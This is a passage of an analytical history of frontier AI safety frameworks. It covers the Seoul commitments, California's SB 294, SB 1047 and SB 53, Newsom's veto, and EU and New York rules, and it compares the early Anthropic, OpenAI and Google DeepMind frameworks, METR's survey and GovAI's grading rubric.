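Governments might eventually have taken over setting the thresholds. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models in extreme cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

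The companies had until the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish their frameworks, and the commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline. About ten of the sixteen had published by around then, several of them in the week or so before the summit, though xAI's was only a draft. METR's later list of twelve companies with frameworks includes two that were not among the original sixteen, Magic and Nvidia. It omits six of the sixteen: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

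### Wiener's bill of intent

California had started earlier, on 13 September 2023, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 294, six days before Anthropic published its policy. It was an "intent bill", which cannot become law as it stands and is meant to invite comments on a plan. TIME reported that the bill was less than three pages long and did not specify how much computation would bring a model under the rules. Wiener admitted that no state agency could yet enforce it.

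Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in its press release for the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that AI laboratories would have to "practice responsible scaling". It added that the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, had been consulted on the bill. Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, said that such policies could remove most of the risk "without meaningfully slowing down innovation". Wiener was therefore trying to make responsible scaling compulsory before any company had published a policy on it.

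Wiener turned the idea into a full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May, the day of the Seoul announcement, as FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows, and the final version passed both houses at the end of August. It would have required a "safety and security protocol", which was a safety framework under another name. Both bills can be matched with the five components that ARC Evals proposed in September 2023:

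| Component | SB 294 (2023) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | When adding unpredictable new abilities would be dangerous | When the developer would shut everything down, including training |
| Protections | Extra safety measures if warning signs appear | Measures that show reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm" |
| Evaluation | Which risks the developer tests for, and how it will improve the tests | A test procedure that also covers modified copies of the model |
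| Response | What the developer would do about warning signs | The ability to shut down promptly; no release at an unreasonable risk |
| Accountability | A reviewing body assesses the plans and audits the developer | A published protocol, yearly outside audits, and lawsuits by the state |

### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill used the same operations threshold as Biden's order and the same numbers to define a large computing cluster. A model had to meet both conditions, so as computing became cheaper, the amount needed to reach $100 million and come under the bill would have risen.

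The bill defined a critical harm as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage also counted if they resulted from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. So did other grave harms of similar severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere, unless the other source was also a large model the bill covered. Anthropic had adopted nearly the same rule in its 2023 footnote on rivals' models.

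In some respects the bill was stricter than the companies' frameworks. A developer would have to write its protocol before it began training, in enough detail for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff would be responsible for compliance, employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and the state's Attorney General could see the full protocol and sue.

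The bill was weaker on training than OpenAI's framework, which ruled out further capability development of a model that remained at Critical after safeguards. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, but it did not prohibit training one. The developer had to protect the model from theft and describe the conditions under which it would stop, but it chose those conditions itself.

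### A split among the companies

The companies that had written frameworks disagreed about the bill. Anthropic (2024), whose own policy most resembled the bill, had first offered to support it if Wiener changed it. On 21 August the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one it had suggested. It said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

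OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He said America needed "a set of federal policies – rather than state ones" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*). Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta warned that the bill would make the state a bad place to develop AI.

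OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. One national rule would also be easier to follow than a different rule in every state. But Altman had proposed licences, which are far more restrictive than a protocol each company writes for itself. No federal bill that could replace SB 1047 was close to passing, and Wiener told KQED, in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, that Congress had "not even come close". Opposing the state bill in favour of federal rules in August 2024 therefore meant, in practice, having no binding rule for the time being.

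### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it selected models by their cost and computation rather than their risk. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

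The point about small models is good. Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for biological models, and SB 1047 did not. But the bill used computation only to determine who had to write a protocol, and the protocol had to address the particular model's risks. An extra threshold could have covered small models.

The objection about settings is weaker, much as Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it only for writing emails.

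Newsom did not reject compulsory frameworks. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing, but he wanted any such law to rest on more evidence. On the day of the veto he recruited AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

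### How far governments shaped the frameworks

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that government pressure produced the first frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both referred to the White House commitments in setting out their policies. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team the day before the British government published the companies' answers. Google DeepMind used the British phrase "responsible capability scaling" for its approach. It published its framework four days before Google promised at Seoul to have one.

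But the idea is older than any of these requests. ARC Evals had been working on it since late 2022, and Anthropic had been drafting its policy for months before Donelan wrote to the companies. Some of the same people also advised governments. Christiano, for example, advised the British taskforce and ran the organisation that Wiener consulted. Because the company policies and the government texts share a source, similar wording is poor evidence that either influenced the other.

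The differences are more informative. The British guide based its thresholds on the risk remaining after safeguards, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind based theirs on capabilities, as ARC Evals had proposed. OpenAI rated risk after safeguards, which is closer to the British suggestion, though it could easily have thought of this independently. The content of the first frameworks seems to owe much more to ARC Evals than to any government.

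Governments probably had more effect on the timing, and on the companies that published frameworks later. Amazon and Meta had no policy on capability scaling when Donelan asked for one in 2023. Both promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, and did so shortly before the Paris deadline. That is hard to explain without the promise, although pressure from customers or the example of competitors may have helped.

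Companies may also have written frameworks because they expected regulation and wanted to influence it. Amodei had called Anthropic's policy a prototype for regulation. If this was their motive, the prospect of government action mattered before governments asked for anything specific, but companies were still free to decide what to write.

The documents can't settle which of these explanations is right. A reference to the White House commitments shows that a company knew about them, and perhaps that it wanted to look cooperative. A company that published just before a summit may have hurried to meet the date, or it may have finished earlier and waited for a larger audience. Internal drafts and board minutes would help distinguish these cases, but none are public. Even those wouldn't show what the companies would have done without government interest.

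### What became law

Newsom's experts published their final report in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces this history from the veto onwards and analyses an earlier draft of the bill, which still used SB 1047's term "safety and security protocol". The committee called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047. It required developers to explain how they managed catastrophic risks but set no standard for them to meet.

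The final law, in force since January 2026, uses the term "frontier AI framework". A large developer must publish one and follow it, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's promises enforceable until it changes them, but it may weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

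New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both state laws face federal opposition. President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI in December 2025. He signed another order in June 2026, under which developers may voluntarily disclose powerful models to the government before release (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order does not require licensing.

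The European Union finished its code of practice in July 2025. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety and security framework covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and to decide in advance which risks it will accept. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a decision that the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 had left to the developer.

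## The first three frameworks compared

The first safety frameworks of Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) and Google DeepMind (May 2024) set out much the same procedure, but the same test result could have led to a different decision at each company. The table compares these original versions, which have since been replaced.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
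| Risk areas | Misuse for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks; autonomous replication | CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy; a search for unknown dangers | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research |
| Form of threshold | One safety level for the whole model, based on its abilities before safeguards | A rating from Low to Critical in each area, before and after safeguards | Seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), based on abilities before safeguards |
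| Test interval | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, and after a major breakthrough in methods | Aim of every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No figure | "Adequate", with no figure |
| What stops training | A warning sign before the next level's containment measures are ready | A Critical rating after safeguards, except for safety work | A warning sign may, if security is not ready |
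| What stops release | Expert red-teamers get seriously dangerous help despite the safeguards | A High or Critical rating after safeguards | A CCL without appropriate safeguards on use; an earlier warning sign may |
| Security | At ASL-3, theft is unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | Hardened by the time a model is High before safeguards | Five levels, none yet assigned to a CCL |
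| Who decides | No one named for most steps; the board approves changes to the policy | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |
| Outside checks | Advice on tests; audits only in the sketch of ASL-4 | Independent audits of the ratings, as often as the company chooses | To be explored |
| Exceptions | An extreme emergency; special access for a few vetted users | None stated | None stated |

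The last row makes Anthropic look more lenient than it was. Anthropic had made the firmest promises, so it had more reason to say when it might break them. OpenAI's leadership could change its framework unless the board objected, and Google DeepMind had promised too little to have much need for an exception.

Anthropic was much vaguer than OpenAI about who would carry out its rules. If a test triggered a warning, someone had to determine whether the test had been too sensitive, but Anthropic did not say who. OpenAI described the people responsible, from the team that ran the tests to the board.

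### A hundredfold increase in effective compute

Suppose each company tests a model and then trains more powerful ones until effective compute has grown a hundredfold. The growth alone would trigger these tests:

- OpenAI: six, at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the starting level
- Anthropic: three, at 4, 16 and 64 times
- Google DeepMind: two, at 6 and 36 times

OpenAI seems to have planned many more tests, but the other two companies also planned tests at set time intervals. If the growth takes a year, quarterly tests could bring Anthropic's total to seven and Google DeepMind's to six. OpenAI set no regular time interval, though it mentioned monthly tests in a hypothetical scenario.

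A hundredfold increase in effective compute might not mean the same thing at each company. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by tracking what models could do, for example by their average error at predicting text held back from training. Google DeepMind's definition, which METR quotes, combines model size, the amount of training data, computation and algorithmic progress. OpenAI did not define the term. Two companies could therefore train identical models and disagree about whether a test was due.

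More importantly, whether a company will notice a danger in time depends on whether its safety buffer is larger than the growth between tests, which the interval alone doesn't show. The table shows the worst case, in which a model fell just short of triggering the alarm at its last test. Anthropic's buffer is the one it stated, and the other two are invented to show how much the result depends on the buffer's size.

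| Company | Growth between tests | Buffer | Worst case at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 1.5× (invented) | The model is a third past the dangerous level |
| Anthropic | 4× | 6× (stated) | The model could still grow by half before reaching it |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | 12× (invented) | The model could still double before reaching it |

With these numbers, the company that tests least often has the most room for error. If OpenAI's buffer were tenfold, OpenAI would have the most room instead. Nobody outside the companies could tell which assumption was closer to the truth.

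Google DeepMind at least defined what its buffer had to achieve. Its early warning tests were meant to flag any model that might reach a CCL before the next round of tests, so a test that worked as intended would have a large enough buffer by definition. OpenAI could treat each rating as a warning of the next one, and also planned to forecast risks. But it did not know how much effective compute separated High from Critical, and Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the two were too close. Anthropic's figure was the easiest to hold the company to, which is how it later became clear that some of its tests had not been designed to meet that figure.

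### Help for a biology student

Suppose a model still in training can give real help with a known biological weapon to someone who has taken only an introductory biology course, and the company has not yet added any safeguards.

Anthropic would require ASL-3 safeguards if the model's help substantially raised the risk compared with search engines and textbooks. If the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and could continue training once it had defined ASL-4. If they weren't, it would pause training. Because this model already has the dangerous ability, rather than only showing early warning signs of it, Anthropic would also lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. It could release the model only after experts had tried hard, and failed, to get dangerous help from it with the safeguards on.

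The model would match OpenAI's description of High almost word for word. OpenAI could not release it until safeguards brought the rating down to Medium, but could continue developing it even if the safeguards made no difference. OpenAI promised to harden its security by this point, but did not say that it would stop training if it hadn't. To reach Medium, OpenAI would mainly have to show that students could no longer get meaningful help with a known weapon. Some danger would remain, since a model rated Medium may still give experts such help.

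Google DeepMind defined an expert as someone with a doctorate or more, so the student counts as a non-expert. If the model's help was significant, it would have reached the Bio amateur enablement level 1 threshold. If the help was smaller, the model might only be approaching it. Either way, the company would write a response plan, which could mean putting the model on hold or designing a more precise test. Google DeepMind aimed to have "appropriate" safeguards in place, but had not decided in advance which ones this threshold required.

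The companies also drew their lines in different places, as small changes to the example show:

| Who gets help, and with what | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, with a known weapon | ASL-3 if the risk rises substantially | Medium | Below both biosecurity thresholds |
| People with basic training, with a known weapon | ASL-3 | High | Bio amateur enablement level 1 |
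| Anyone at all, with a known weapon | ASL-3 or higher | Critical | Bio amateur enablement level 1 |
| Experts, with a new and highly dangerous weapon | ASL-3 or higher | Critical | Bio expert enablement level 1 |

If the model could help anyone, not just people with some training, OpenAI would have to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered its rating to High. Google DeepMind's threshold would stay the same. If the weapon were chemical instead of biological, Anthropic and OpenAI would apply the same rules. Google DeepMind had no threshold for chemical weapons, although it already tested its models for chemical dangers.

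### One level or a rating for each risk

A single safety level makes sense for security. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, so a company can't protect the model's knowledge of biology and leave its hacking skills unprotected. One level is also easier to explain, and staff can prepare a single set of safeguards.

The drawback is that some of those safeguards may have little to do with the danger that triggered them. Under Anthropic's policy, a model could reach ASL-3 because it showed early signs of autonomous replication. Experts would still have to spend dozens of hours on each weapons subject before Anthropic could release the model, even if it was poor at biology and chemistry.

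OpenAI gave three reasons for rating each risk separately. Evaluators can draw out more of a model's abilities if they fine-tune it for one kind of task at a time, specialists can design the tests for their own field, and the company can choose safeguards for a particular danger without disrupting everything else.

Rating each risk separately can miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities. A model rated Medium for both persuasion and cybersecurity might talk an employee into revealing a password and then use it to break into a network. OpenAI could still release that model. It acknowledged that the risks were likely to interact, but gave no rule for combining the ratings.

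The two approaches were more alike in practice than their terms suggest. A model's highest rating in any area determined how well OpenAI had to protect the whole model, much as Anthropic's single level did. Separate ratings are more useful for safeguards on use, because a filter for questions about pathogens does nothing to stop someone from using the model for hacking.

### Before or after safeguards

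Testing a model before adding safeguards is the cautious choice, because safeguards can fail and anyone who steals the model can remove many of them. A company that tests only the version with safeguards may also not notice that the underlying model is becoming more dangerous with each round of training.

Judging the model with its safeguards in place is fairer to its users, since that is the version they get. A model that knows enough biology to help with a weapon may also be valuable in medical research. If a company could never take its safeguards into account, it might have to withhold such a model from everyone, and it would have less reason to build good safeguards.

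Anthropic and OpenAI each used both approaches for decisions about release, but they differed over training. There, Anthropic considered whether a dangerous model was secure, while OpenAI considered mainly how dangerous the model was after safeguards. OpenAI's choice is harder to defend because its own staff needed copies without safeguards for testing, and a rating of the model with safeguards gives little information about the danger from those copies.

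A rating after safeguards also depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 attempts to get dangerous help looks quite safe in a short test, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic specified a minimum effort for its expert testers, whereas OpenAI promised to look for the "worst known case" without saying how long evaluators should search. A specified minimum is more useful to outsiders because they can ask whether the company met it.

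### Safeguards named now or later

If a company names its safeguards in advance, staff know what to build, outsiders know what to check, and the company will find it harder to lower the standard once a nearly finished model is waiting for release. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules, for example, required it to keep records of prompts and responses for at least 30 days. Anthropic also promised to fix newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. A flaw that might lead to disaster within ten days would then need a fix within five.

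Waiting to specify safeguards lets a company use what it learns in the meantime. A safeguard that looks sensible at first may prove useless, and the right one may depend on who will use the model. Google DeepMind also said it wanted to tailor its safeguards to each case because a dangerous ability may be closely tied to a beneficial one, though a provisional list would have allowed for that.

OpenAI set a target and mostly left the choice of safeguards open. Its engineers could use any combination that brought the rating down to Medium. In 2023 the tests weren't reliable enough for this rule, and OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative. A company relying on a weak test could meet the target with weak safeguards. If the tests were reliable, this would be the most sensible rule, because users need a safe model, whichever safeguards it uses.

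For ASL-3, Anthropic combined a list of required measures with a test in which an expert red team had to fail to get around them. This was the strongest of the three designs on paper, since red-teaming might expose a mistake in the list, and the list would still provide some protection if the red team missed something. It was also the most demanding to follow, and Anthropic had worked it out for only one level.

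### METR's common elements

METR published the first edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* on 29 August 2024. It revised the comparison in November, after Anthropic had replaced its original policy, so the new edition compares the second version of Anthropic's policy with the first versions of the other two frameworks.

METR found eight elements in all three companies' frameworks: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on use, conditions for halting, plans to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, a schedule for those tests, some form of accountability, and a way to update the document. The overlap is unsurprising, since METR had proposed much of this format and advised Anthropic, but it shows that the format was flexible enough for three competitors with rather different ideas about safety.

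METR slightly overstated what the frameworks required in two places. It described the conditions for halting as "commitments", although Google DeepMind could respond to a warning with a more precise test instead of a halt. It also wrote that all three companies required tests both at regular intervals and after a large rise in effective compute. This is doubtful for OpenAI, whose framework sets no fixed calendar interval.

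The newest edition, of 9 December 2025, covers twelve companies. It lists nine elements because METR now counts halting release and halting development separately. All twelve companies had safeguards on use, accountability measures and a way to update their policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Seven had plans to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, without which a company may never discover it has reached a threshold. By METR's count, six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

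These counts show which topics companies wrote about, but not how demanding their rules were. METR credits xAI with conditions for halting release and quotes two, both numerical. The model must answer fewer than 5 per cent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK must stay below 50 per cent. METR also credits Anthropic with conditions for halting release, based on a rule that the company would withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if temporary measures failed. xAI's conditions are easier to check, but a model could be dishonest in 49 per cent of cases and still meet the second one. METR notes that some policies differ substantially and does not try to rank them.

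### A rubric without grades

Three researchers at GovAI tried to provide the missing judgement. In September 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

| Criterion | What graders would ask |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Robustness | Does it allow for mistakes and surprises, for instance with safety margins? |
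| Feasibility | Can the company do what it has promised? |
| Compliance | Is the company likely to do it? |
| Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the promises and the reasons for them? |
| External scrutiny | Do independent experts review the framework and check how the company applies it? |

Twenty-one specific indicators help graders apply these criteria. One indicator for transparency is whether the framework is described completely enough for someone else to implement it. None of the three original texts would do very well on this, though Anthropic's autonomy test comes close.

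Alaga and colleagues did not want graders to judge credibility by current industry practice. They thought an ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe, in which case even the best framework in the industry could deserve a poor grade.

They did not grade any real framework. Their paper contains a table of grades for five frameworks, but all five are hypothetical and only illustrate the method. They suggested three ways of producing real grades:

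- **Survey.** Independent experts grade each criterion, ideally with more than 20 taking part. This is the cheapest method, but few people know enough to do it well.
- **Delphi study.** Experts grade the frameworks, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and grade again. They may learn from the discussion, or they may simply move towards the most prominent person in the room.
- **Audit.** Graders get access to confidential documents and important staff.

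Only an audit could answer some of the questions properly. A survey of experts would only collect guesses about them. An outsider can read that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reports to the board, but can't tell whether product managers put pressure on that person. OpenAI's framework doesn't show whether the Preparedness team has enough people to run its required tests.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders might struggle to tell six grades apart, and that the rubric weights every criterion equally although some probably matter more. Equal weighting is especially important for these three companies, because frameworks that are stronger on credibility are often weaker on feasibility. Anthropic promised safeguards that Amodei said would take research breakthroughs, so it might get a good grade for credibility and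 a poor one for feasibility. Google DeepMind made few promises and could keep them easily, so it would probably get the opposite grades. An average could make the two frameworks look equally good, so Alaga and colleagues were right to prefer seven separate grades to one overall score.
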